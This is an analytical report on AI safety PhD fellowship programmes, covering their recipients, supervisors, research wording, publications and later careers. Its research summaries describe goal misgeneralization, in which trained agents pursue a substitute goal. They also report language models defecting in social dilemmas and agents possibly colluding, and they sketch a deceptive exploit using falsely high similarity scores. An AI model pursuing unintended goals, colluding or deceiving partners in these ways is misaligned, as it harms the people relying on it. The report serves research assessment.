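Of the 74 recipients whose PhD university is known, 30% were at Berkeley and 80% were at the five universities with the most recipients. Fifty-five were in the United States and 13 in the United Kingdom. Only Claude Formanek, at the University of Cape Town, was outside North America and Europe, although Open Philanthropy and the Cooperative AI Foundation accepted applicants from anywhere.

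Most of these universities have strong machine learning departments, so a funder that selects for academic excellence would probably pick many of their students even if it ignored where they studied. None of the funders has published how many applicants came from each university, so outsiders can't tell whether an applicant from Berkeley had better odds than an equally good one from elsewhere.

The nine people without a PhD university are all Cooperative AI fellows. Four were still studying for a bachelor's or master's degree, two were doing research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and two gave no current position. The ninth, Chandler Smith, was a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation itself when it announced the class of 2025. The foundation's staff helped assess that year's applications, and the foundation did not explain in its announcement how it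 handled one from a colleague, though Smith may have joined only after applying.

Open Philanthropy mostly chose people who had already started a PhD, so the award came too late to affect that decision. Only six of its 41 fellows were incoming students, three of them in the class of 2022.

### Supervisors

The next table lists every supervisor with at least three fellows, and also David Krueger and Jakob Foerster, who had two each. Several other professors also had two. These are minimum counts, because some fellows did not name a supervisor.

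| Supervisor | Open Phil | Buterin | Cooperative AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | Ding, Hendrycks, Jagadeesan | Jones, Pan, Yin | – | 6 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Jenner, Laidlaw, Treutlein | Jenner, Treutlein | Bedaywi, Lauffer | 5 |
| Moritz Hardt, Berkeley | Ding, Jagadeesan, Lydia Liu, Milli | – | – | 4 |
| Michael I. Jordan, Berkeley | Jagadeesan, Lydia Liu, Simchowitz | – | – | 3 |
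| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | – | Oesterheld | Berker, Tewolde | 3 |
| Philip Torr, Oxford | – | Sharma | Karbing, Motwani | 3 |
| David Krueger, Cambridge | Anwar, Langosco | Anwar | – | 2 |
| Jakob Foerster, Oxford | – | – | Chirra, Letcher | 2 |

Steinhardt works on making machine learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. The Future of Life Institute's pages *Erik Jones*, *Alexander Pan* and *Kayo Yin* profile his three students with Buterin fellowships. The Hertz Foundation's undated page *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* describes him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. This role means that the funder and one of the most frequent supervisors already knew each other. However, the funder's announcements do not mention him as a selector, and strong students of a well-known safety researcher would have been obvious candidates anyway.

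Russell is the only supervisor in the table with students in all three programmes. He founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and six fellows had done research with the centre before their awards: Jenner, Cynthia Chen, Lauro Langosco, Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tianyi Qiu. A seventh, Rachel Freedman, was doing her PhD there but did not name her supervisor.

Open Philanthropy also chose four of Hardt's students between 2019 and 2021. They mostly studied how people respond to learning systems and how those systems affect society.

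The Cooperative AI fellows cluster around other groups. Conitzer runs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, where Caspar Oesterheld was assistant director. Oesterheld's biography doesn't mention a supervisor, but Filan (2023) introduced him in an interview as Conitzer's student. Another fellow, Nathaniel Sauerberg, had visited the lab. At Oxford, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Torr jointly supervised two fellows, and Foerster's two students both joined in 2026.

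The Future of Life Institute may have encouraged some of this clustering. It tells fellowship applicants on its *AI Existential Safety Community* page to use its list of researchers to find a mentor, and the institute's professors include Russell and Conitzer. Students in an established safety group are also more likely to hear about these awards and know someone who has won one. Fellows soon became supervisors too. Chris Maddison, from the class of 2018, was already co-supervising Dami Choi at Toronto when Open Philanthropy chose her in 2020.

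### Five fellows

Noam Brown, from the class of 2018, was a researcher whose poker system, Libratus, had beaten top players. He studied at Carnegie Mellon, working on games of imperfect information, in which players cannot see everything their opponents know. Before his PhD he had developed algorithmic trading strategies, then researched the effects of algorithmic trading at the Federal Reserve. Open Philanthropy's biography of him does not mention AI risk, although strategic reasoning between competing agents is now a central subject for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

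Aidan Gomez, chosen in 2019, was working at Oxford on scaling single neural networks towards trillions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and hundreds of tasks. This was research on making AI more capable, which the Future of Life Institute excludes by default. Gomez also took what Open Philanthropy called a "humanist stance" on the applications of machine learning and their risks.

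Lydia Liu, in the same class, wanted theoretical guarantees that learning algorithms would be reliable and have good long-term effects on society. She was interested in who gains and who loses from these algorithms in settings that change over time. A lender's algorithm, for example, can affect borrowers' finances and therefore the data it later receives. When Open Philanthropy chose her, Liu already had a best paper award from a leading conference and a fellowship from Microsoft.

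Dan Hendrycks, from the class of 2020, was closer to what most people now mean by a safety researcher. At Berkeley he was trying to identify the components necessary for safe AI. He measured and improved how models performed in situations unlike their training, and he was building tasks to test a model's alignment with human values. For the same class, Open Philanthropy also chose Cody Coleman, who wanted to reduce the cost of producing state-of-the-art models, and Stanislav Fort, who applied machine learning to physics.

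Erik Jenner, who joined both programmes in 2022, looked for techniques that would still work on very powerful future systems. He had studied physics and then AI, and had already researched reward learning. He wanted to make learned reward models easier to interpret and to understand the mathematical structure of reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour. Of the five, only Jenner described his whole research programme in terms of aligning advanced AI.

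### How many worked on alignment

As a simple measure of the change, column I in the table below counts the biographies that use "align", "aligned", "aligning" or "alignment" for making AI follow human values, preferences or intentions. Column II adds anyone who mentioned making AI safe or learning what people want. Column III counts "robust", "reliable" and related words.

| Open Phil class | Fellows | I: alignment | II: alignment, safety or human goals | III: robust or reliable |
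|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Qian Huang, from the class of 2022, wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning. Including her would raise that year's alignment count to seven, but her main interest seems to have been reasoning ability.

The word alone is a poor guide to individual fellows' work. Adam Gleave did not use it, although he worked on value learning, which tries to infer what people want. He had developed a way to check learned reward functions and had shown that an AI player can make an opponent fail by acting seemingly at random. Tan Zhi-Xuan, whom Open Philanthropy chose in 2021, wanted to infer human goals and values from models of how people reason. Even the wider count leaves out Ethan Perez, though he was working on algorithms that could answer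 questions people cannot, which raises the problem of how people could supervise such a system.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Alistair Letcher, a 2026 fellow of the Cooperative AI Foundation, used the word to say that aligning AI with humanity is less pressing than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else.

The jump in 2022 still looks real, because it appears in both the narrow and the wider counts. In the wider count, the share rose from seven of the first 30 fellows to eight of the last 11. The low numbers before 2022 also support Catherine Olsson's remark that most of the class of 2020 were not early-career safety researchers.

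Joint selection with the Future of Life Institute probably explains much of the increase. Four of the five jointly selected fellows used the word, and the fifth, Johannes Treutlein, wanted AI systems to remain safe as they became more capable. Among the six whom Open Philanthropy funded alone, only Laidlaw and Langosco used it in the narrow sense. That is still a higher share than among the previous 30 fellows, of whom three did, but the numbers are small. If the five uses were distributed at random among these 36 fellows, at least two would be among the six almost one time in five.

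Open Philanthropy's staff had changed as well. Daniel Dewey was a grant investigator for each class from 2018 to 2021, and Olsson joined him in 2020. The 2022 announcement lists no investigator, but Asya Bergal had advertised that round. The last version of the criteria was also stricter about catastrophic risk. The new staff, the stricter wording and the shared awards all affected the same class, so the biographies cannot be used to separate their effects.

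Alignment was also becoming a more familiar word in machine learning. In September 2021, a month before the last Open Phil round closed, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and two colleagues published the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page lists alignment, meaning steering machine learning systems, as one of the agenda's four problems. Applicants may have picked up the word without changing their research. But its growing popularity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the wider count rose too, and students had been describing work on human preferences in other words for years.

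The word was in wide use by 2025 and 2026, yet only seven or eight of the 30 Cooperative AI fellows used it for their subject or mentioned it in this sense. A low share is expected because the foundation focuses on settings with several agents. Still, it suggests that a programme's choice of subject affects the count more than the word's general popularity does.

### Safety training before the fellowship

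Five Cooperative AI fellows had already taken part in MATS or were doing so when the foundation chose them. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, runs programmes lasting a few months in which participants do safety research with a mentor. Smith and Sauerberg, from the class of 2025, were former MATS scholars, and Sauerberg had also held a summer research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the class of 2026, Jennifer Za Nzambi and Akash Agrawal were doing research at MATS, and Aashiq Muhamed had been a MATS scholar twice.

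None of the 41 Open Phil biographies mentions MATS, which started around the time of the programme's last round. Early fellows more often had experience at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, or in a university lab. A selector in 2026 can look at a safety project an applicant has already finished and ask the mentor about it. This makes the applicant easier to judge, but it also means that an earlier programme may have helped draw the person into the field.

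The Buterin fellows of 2026 include people with much more experience. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart* page, she took part in MATS in 2023, then founded and led the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. She later founded a project to protect AI data centres from attacks by nation states. The Future of Life Institute's *Yawen Duan* page describes Duan as a senior safety researcher at the Safe AI Forum who had led work on a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab.

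## What the fellows published and where

The Future of Life Institute lists some of its fellows' papers on its fellowship page. Open Philanthropy and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced their classes of fellows without listing papers, and mostly referred readers to the fellows' own websites and Google Scholar profiles. The institute's list has 15 entries and covers only five fellows, so counting its entries wouldn't reveal how much a typical fellow published.

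### Where doctoral students publish

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The largest general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Researchers who work on language also publish at ACL, EMNLP and the newer COLM, and those who study interacting agents often choose AAAI, IJCAI or AAMAS. Reviewers at these conferences reject most submissions. The organisers assign a few accepted papers a talk, called an oral, and the rest a poster. ACL also publishes Findings, a companion volume for papers that reviewers thought sound but the organisers left out of the main programme.

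Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference. They review papers more lightly and accept unfinished work. A student can later expand a workshop paper and submit it to a main conference, so counting both versions would count the same research twice.

Journals matter less in this field than in most sciences. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions all year and asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports the claims. Results occasionally appear in general science journals. Noam Brown, an Open Phil fellow from 2018, co-wrote a 2022 paper in *Science* with many others about an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy.

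Most researchers also post their papers on the preprint server arXiv, where anyone can read them before or without peer review. AI safety researchers often publish ideas as blog or forum posts too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) takes one of its basic distinctions from a 2018 post on Paul Christiano's blog and cites two 2019 posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field.

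A machine learning thesis often consists of several papers by the student with an introduction that connects them. The first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the supervisor. Universities hiring new professors look closely at first-author papers from selective conferences, along with letters of recommendation. They give little weight to forum posts, even those widely read by safety researchers. So a student who wants an academic job, regardless of who funds them, has good reason to choose projects that ordinary reviewers will recognise as machine learning.

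### The Future of Life Institute's list

Four of the 15 entries are for 2023 papers by Buterin fellows other than Zhijing Jin. Stephen Casper is the first author of two. One is about red teaming language models, or searching for inputs that make them misbehave. The other, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is about the standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. The institute also credits that paper to Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar. Casper contributed to a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and Yawen Duan contributed to a long survey of AI alignment, but neither was the first author.

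The institute cites all four papers as preprints, the form in which they first circulated. The citations don't show that the papers remained unpublished, since a preprint can pass peer review later.

The other 11 entries come from the Jinesis AI Lab, Jin's research group. Five appeared at main conferences (two at NeurIPS and one each at ACL, EMNLP and COLM), two in ACL Findings, and four at workshops or smaller meetings. Jin is the first author of one paper and the second author of two, so this list, which would be a very good record for one doctoral student, is better read as the group's. The Future of Life Institute now describes her as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and at least seven of the papers date from 2025, so many of them are probably her students' work.

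Even the paper on which Jin is first author is hard to credit to the fellowship. It is about how well language models predict people's moral judgements about when a rule can be broken, and it appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, the year of her award. NeurIPS takes submissions in spring, so she must have done most of the research before the money could have made much difference.

The list also leaves out many papers. It has none by Caspar Oesterheld or Johannes Treutlein, Buterin fellows from 2023 and 2022, although they are the first two authors on *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. It also omits the 2025 paper that Anwar wrote with Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Outside Jin's group the list stops in 2023, most likely because nobody kept it up to date.

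### Goal misgeneralization

An AI system can learn a skill well but use it for the wrong purpose. Suppose a designer trains a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to seek the corner instead of the cheese. The two goals produce almost the same behaviour in training, so the designer doesn't notice the difference. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still runs skilfully to the corner.

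Lauro Langosco, a 2022 Open Phil fellow, was the first author of one of the two 2022 papers that introduced the term "goal misgeneralization" and demonstrated the failure, in which a trained agent learns a different goal from the intended one. His group modified video games so that nothing in training distinguished the intended goal from a simpler substitute. In one game, CoinRun, the agent learned the intended goal if 2% of the training levels separated the two. The group did not test smaller shares. The paper came out in the year of Langosco's award, too early for the fellowship to have funded much of it.

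Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how rare such levels can be. Three of the seven authors were fellows. Anwar had held his award since 2022, and Karim Abdel Sadek and Hannah Erlebach joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's first class in January 2025. According to Abdel Sadek's biography in the foundation's announcement, he was already working on goal misgeneralization as an intern in David Krueger's lab, so the project started before his award. The paper's acknowledgements mention a different fellowship, run by ERA in Cambridge, but none of the three doctoral programmes. The acknowledgements also thank three other fellows (Langosco, Clare Lyle and Niklas Lauffer) for discussions or comments.

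The first part of the paper is a mathematical argument about standard training, which aims to maximise an agent's average score over a fixed set of levels. Let α be the share of training levels in which the true goal and the substitute require different behaviour, and scale the scores so that each level is worth at most 1. An agent that always follows the substitute loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training only finds a solution within some small distance ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, the agent that ignores the cheese is within that distance, so training can produce it.

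The same agent can do very badly after deployment. If the two goals call for different behavior in a share β of the new levels, and pursuing the substitute goal can lose more than C points in each of them, the average loss can exceed βC. Suppose that 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and that training gets within 0.02 of the best average score. An agent that never looks for cheese would meet that standard. If every maze after deployment had the cheese away from the corner, and the agent lost more than half a point in each by ignoring it, its average loss would also exceed half a point.

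The proposed alternative is to train on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent achieves. Instead of sampling levels at random, an adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to keep that worst case as small as possible. In symbols, where V is the expected score of policy π on level θ, the regret is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

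with the maximum taken over all policies π′. Training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

This objective rules out the mouse's mistake, because if an agent ignored the cheese, the adversary could increase its regret by moving the cheese. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level and on any mix of levels it meets after deployment.

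The paper states that the guarantee depends on two assumptions: the designer can create levels that separate the goals, and the reward is correct in those levels. The second assumption may often fail in practice, because people make mistakes about rewards in unusual situations they did not anticipate.

The researchers then tested the idea in three simple grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the agent could learn to look for the dish instead. The third had keys and chests. Training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but test levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that kept collecting keys wasted time. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no revealing levels and with only revealing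 levels.

Ordinary training produced the intended behaviour only when about 10% of training levels were revealing in the corner and key worlds, and 1% in the dish world. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general safety margin, though the environments differ too much for this to contradict Langosco's result. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below that. The most advanced adversary, which edits old levels to make new ones, worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but only when given the exact best possible score.

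That last condition is hard to meet in complicated tasks, where nobody knows the best possible score. The mazes were small enough for a graph algorithm to calculate it, but a practical method has to estimate it, for example from the best score the agent has ever achieved on that level. With this estimate, training with the same adversary worked worse than ordinary training in the key world. High scores were hard to reach by luck when there were few chests, so the estimated regret was too low on the levels that mattered.

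Regret-based training looks promising for simulated agents but unproven for anything larger. According to the paper, more capable AI would also make a better adversary, which might help the method keep up with the systems it trains. The experiments used mazes on a 15-by-15 grid, so they can't test that argument.

### Cooperation between language models

Two of the best-documented papers from the Cooperative AI Foundation's programme are about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

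*Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper from Jin's group on the institute's list, reported that language models trained to reason step by step become free-riders in a related game about contributing to a common fund. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revisited this finding in *CoopEval* and found that newer models defected almost every time in one-shot games, including those that answered without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time. The researchers suspect that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which could explain why models that answer without reasoning now defect too.

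Emanuel Tewolde, a joint first author, is in the foundation's 2025 class, and the paper acknowledges partial support from the fellowship. Jin, as head of her lab, was one of two joint senior authors. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and in a one-shot dilemma a player does that by defecting. A model that defected was therefore following its instructions correctly. The experiment doesn't show how the same models would behave if a user asked them to be fair or gave no instruction about points. The result does matter for agents that people use to get the best deal for themselves, which is the case the researchers have in mind.

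They therefore looked for rules that would make cooperation pay even for selfish players. They compared four kinds:

- Repetition has the same two players meet again and again, so that each can respond to what the other did before.
- Reputation gives players new partners each round but lets them see the partners' past behaviour. One version shows only the partner's own record, and another adds the records of earlier partners.
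- Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose rules everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts let players agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

Suppose both players agree to a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 2 points. A lone defector then keeps 1 of the 3 points and the cooperator gets 2, so cooperating is worth 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting is worth 1. A mediator can achieve something similar by promising to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Neither player can then gain by refusing to delegate while the other does.

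Game theorists already knew that each of these rules could support cooperation between rational players, and the paper brings the proofs together in one theorem. To test whether language models would also cooperate under them, Tewolde and colleagues ran six models against one another in four social dilemmas and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In the table below, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

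| Rule | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any special rule, selection removed the more cooperative models and made everyone slightly worse off. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it had the opposite effect, because the models that interpreted the rules correctly earned more. This is encouraging for designers of markets or protocols for AI agents, since a rule that works only on cooperative agents would probably fail under competition.

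Information about reputation surprisingly reduced cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and even less when given extra information about earlier partners. People in an older experiment cited in the paper tended to do the reverse and gave more under indirect reciprocity than under direct. The paper suggests that long histories may confuse the models but leaves the question open.

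Contracts and mediation scored well partly because the simulation enforced them perfectly and at no cost. According to the paper, people often can't transfer what they value, and agents could use the same tools to collude against everyone else. Each combination of models, games and rules ran only three times, so the totals are more reliable than any single match.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tried another route to cooperation. Tewolde is again a joint first author, and Ratip Emin Berker, also from the class of 2025, is a co-author. (Akash Kundu and another author were in the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a different programme with a confusingly similar name.)

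Many AI agents run on the same model or on models with similar training. If you knew the other player nearly always made the same choice as you, cooperating might look better, because it would probably mean you both cooperate. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because your choice is evidence about the other player's, but causal decision theorists reject it because your choice doesn't cause theirs.

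In a 2023 paper, Oesterheld and Treutlein studied cooperation between learning agents that receive a trustworthy signal of how different they are, but they assumed the signal was available. Kundu and colleagues then asked how language models respond to such a signal and how to calculate it.

They told nine models that their similarity to the other player was 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten cases at 80% but never at higher levels, and GPT-4o seemed to choose more or less at random.

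The paper also offers a theory of this behaviour. Let b be the probability that the other player will switch strategy if you do. A shared strategy s is stable if no player can gain by switching to another strategy s′, once they allow for the chance that the other player switches too:

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s).

Here u is a player's expected points, and the second argument is a mixture of the other player's two possible strategies. If b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which players expect no reaction. If b is 1, the players are exact copies, and only the best shared strategy is stable.

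With the payoffs given earlier, two cooperating players get 2 points each. A player who switches to defection gets 3 if the other keeps cooperating and 1 if the other switches too. The average is 3 − 2b, which exceeds 2 only when b is below one half, so mutual cooperation is stable when similarity is at least 50%. The six models cooperated only at somewhat higher scores, and a different assumption about what a dissimilar player would do may explain this. If the other player makes the same choice with probability equal to the similarity and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperation gives the higher average only above 75%.

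The theory also predicts that cooperation is harder in larger groups. If n players all have similarity b, a stable strategy can fall short of the best shared one by up to R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹), where R is the range of possible payoffs. For a range of 3 points and a similarity of 95%, the limit is 0.15 points with two players and about 1.1 with ten. In the experiments, too, cooperation became very difficult with more than two players.

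The similarity scores came from models' answers to existing tests on subjects such as moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge and personality. The most worrying result is that the choice of test hardly affected the models' behavior. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models compared their own reasoning with the other player's, they consistently judged the two to be very similar.

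Anyone who controls such a score could report a falsely high similarity, wait for the other agent to cooperate, and then defect. The method was among the three most effective in the paper's comparison, but it would need a source of scores that both sides had good reason to trust.

Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Meulemans and colleagues in which agents infer their similarity from past interactions, which would remove the need for an outside score. Oesterheld reported in 2025 that more capable language models tend to favour evidential decision theory, and Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues, similarity may matter more to future agents than to the fairly small models Kundu and colleagues tested.

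### What counts as a safety paper

The Future of Life Institute's definition of AI existential safety research works poorly for sorting papers, because many topics qualify only if the researcher has a plan for applying the work to existential risk. A fellowship application can describe that plan, but an eight-page conference paper usually doesn't, and reviewers may not want it to.

The papers from Jin's lab show how hard it is to decide what counts as existential safety research. Judging by their titles, three are about the safeguards that stop models from answering harmful requests, two about cooperation, two about how models work internally, and four about moral or political values, including one on how countries moderate online content. The institute lists them under "AI Safety Papers", a broader label than existential safety. The interpretability papers might meet the institute's own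 definition of existential safety, but it would take a lot of explanation to show that the content moderation paper does.

The next table applies the definition to eight papers with a fellow as first or joint first author. The papers come from the institute's list and from the recent work described above, including its references, so they aren't a random sample and can't be used to estimate how much fellows publish. "Needs a plan" means the topic would qualify only as part of a larger argument about existential risk.

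| First author | Paper | Outlet | Timing | Existential safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin | *When to Make Exceptions* | NeurIPS 2022 | Mostly before the award | Needs a plan |
| Casper | *Explore, Establish, Exploit* | Preprint, 2023 | During | Probably |
| Casper | *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* | Preprint, 2023 | During | Yes |
| Oesterheld | *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* | NeurIPS 2023 | Same year as the award | Possibly, as a formalism |
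| Berker | *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* | AAAI 2025 | Before the award | Needs a plan |
| Abdel Sadek | *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* | Preprint, 2025 | Begun before the award | Yes |
| Tewolde | *CoopEval* | ICML 2026 | During | Needs a plan |
| Tewolde | *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* | Preprint, 2026 | During | Needs a plan |

Casper's paper on open problems easily qualifies, because the institute's first example of qualifying research is a list of technical problems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the relevance of their own work by citing the view that goal misgeneralization is one of the main ways advanced systems could become dangerous. They also point out that making a system more capable without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse.

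The two papers by Tewolde are harder to classify. *CoopEval* calls the models' defection a safety concern but does not argue that it could lead to a catastrophe. Yet both papers fit what the Cooperative AI Foundation asked for. Both involve several agents with conflicting goals, and their results could apply to later systems. Counting papers by the institute's definition would underrate the foundation's fellows for doing what their funder wanted. Using each funder's definition would be fairer to the fellows but would make the programmes impossible to compare.

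Only four of the eight papers clearly date from the award period. Conferences review papers months before they meet, so Berker had almost certainly finished his AAAI paper before the foundation named him a fellow in January 2025. Counting papers by year of publication would still attribute that paper to the fellowship.

The same problem affects the early Open Phil classes, because the funder chose people who had already published well. According to their biographies, four of the 15 fellows in the classes of 2018 and 2019 had won or shared a best paper award at NeurIPS or ICML before they were chosen. Smitha Milli, from the class of 2019, co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite on how a designer's reward can be wrong in unusual cases. Adam Gleave had demonstrated his seemingly random attacks on game-playing AI before he received the fellowship in 2022.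 According to Open Philanthropy, he was then investigating whether systems that outperform people at a narrow task have the same weakness, which is the part of his research that overlapped with the fellowship.

Some of the fellows' most widely used work may not appear as a first-author paper. Maksym Andriushchenko, from the class of 2022, helped develop RobustBench, an ongoing public comparison of how well image classifiers resist inputs designed to fool them. Cody Coleman, from the class of 2020, worked on DAWNBench and MLPerf, which measure how fast hardware and software can train and run models. Other researchers can rely on a benchmark for years, but it adds at most one entry for its builder to a count of first-author papers. RobustBench is also much closer to AI safety than MLPerf is, so a separate count of benchmarks would need a rule for which ones to include.

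## Where the fellows worked afterwards

Three of the twelve former fellows in the table below do academic research on AI safety. Another four are academics who mainly study something else, or study safety only in a loose sense. None has a safety role at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general models), though two have other roles at OpenAI. The remaining three work for other companies.

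Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have chosen 53 fellows, counting each of the five who held both awards once. The table covers 12 of them, including the entire Open Phil class of 2018, but only half of the class of 2019 and one person from the class of 2022. The other 41 have not been traced. A longer search would probably find most of them, since most of the Open Phil biographies refer readers to the fellow's own website.

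The missing classes probably include a larger share of safety researchers, since far more of the 2022 fellows were already working on alignment. Among fellows from the classes of 2020 to 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave are known for founding safety non-profits, Ethan Perez and Collin Burns for joining frontier AI companies, and Peter Henderson as a professor. These five are not in the count because nobody has checked their current jobs for it, and because adding only the famous fellows would bias it. The four people from 2019 may already bias it in the same way, so only the class of 2018 gives a proper rate.

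### How the count works

Each person has one code for their employer and another for their work. The employer codes are university, frontier AI company, other company, non-profit and government body, with a separate code for people still doing a PhD. Someone with two employers is coded under the one where they hold a faculty post. This applies only to Chris Maddison, who works for both the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind.

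A safety role is a job, at any employer, whose main stated work is reducing risks from AI systems. An academic safety researcher has a university or public research post and writes mainly about AI safety. Reading each academic's recent papers would be the best test, but the codes below rest mostly on how the academics or their employers describe the research. This test is more generous, because it is easier to mention safety in a biography than to write papers about it.

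Each job is dated by the latest evidence for it. Most of the evidence is from 2026, but the evidence for Felix Berkenkamp's job is from April 2024, and he could easily have moved since. A dash means that the first job after the PhD is not established.

| Fellow | Class | First job after the PhD | Latest known job | Date | Safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Postdoc, Berkeley | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Feb 2026 | Yes |
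| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Same as latest | Assistant professor, Toronto, and research scientist, Google DeepMind | June 2026 | No |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | – | Research scientist, Bosch | April 2024 | On a broader definition |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | – | Postdoc, UC San Francisco | July 2026 | No |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | – | Researcher, OpenAI | March 2026 | No |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | – | Researcher, OpenAI | July 2026 | No |
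| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Same as latest | Lecturer, Princeton | July 2026 | On a broader definition |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Same as latest | Chief executive, Cohere | Aug 2026 | No |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | Stein Fellow, Stanford | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Aug 2026 | Yes |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | Postdoc, Prescient Design | Co-founder, Guide Labs | June 2026 | On a broader definition |
| Lydia Liu | 2019 | Postdoc, Cornell | Assistant professor, Princeton | Aug 2026 | On the broadest definition |
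| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | – | Assistant professor, Toronto | 2026 | Yes |

Four of the twelve first took a temporary research or teaching post before moving to their current jobs. A count of first jobs would list Adebayo as a postdoc in biotechnology and omit his company.

The next table shows employers by class and the share of each class that is still untraced. The row above the total covers Buterin fellows who had no Open Phil award.

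| Class | People | University | Frontier AI company | Other company | Untraced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil 2018 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Open Phil 2019 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Open Phil 2020 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Open Phil 2021 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Open Phil 2022 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Buterin only, 2022 to 2026 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 77% |

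None of the twelve works for a non-profit or a government body. If Hendrycks and Gleave are still at the non-profits they founded, the count includes no one at a non-profit only because it leaves out their classes.

### How the definition of safety changes the answer

A strict count of fellows working on AI safety might include only those who name the safety of AI systems as a main aim. A broader count might add those who research robustness, interpretability or robots that learn without causing damage. The broadest would also include those who study fairness or the effects of algorithms on society.

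| Work that counts as safety | At universities | At frontier AI companies | At other companies | Total of 12 | Class of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety named as a main aim | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 7 |
| Also robustness, interpretability and robot safety | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 of 7 |
| Also fairness and social effects | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 of 7 |

The total rises from three to seven without anyone changing jobs. The number in safety roles at frontier AI companies stays at zero, because the two people at OpenAI work on making its models more capable.

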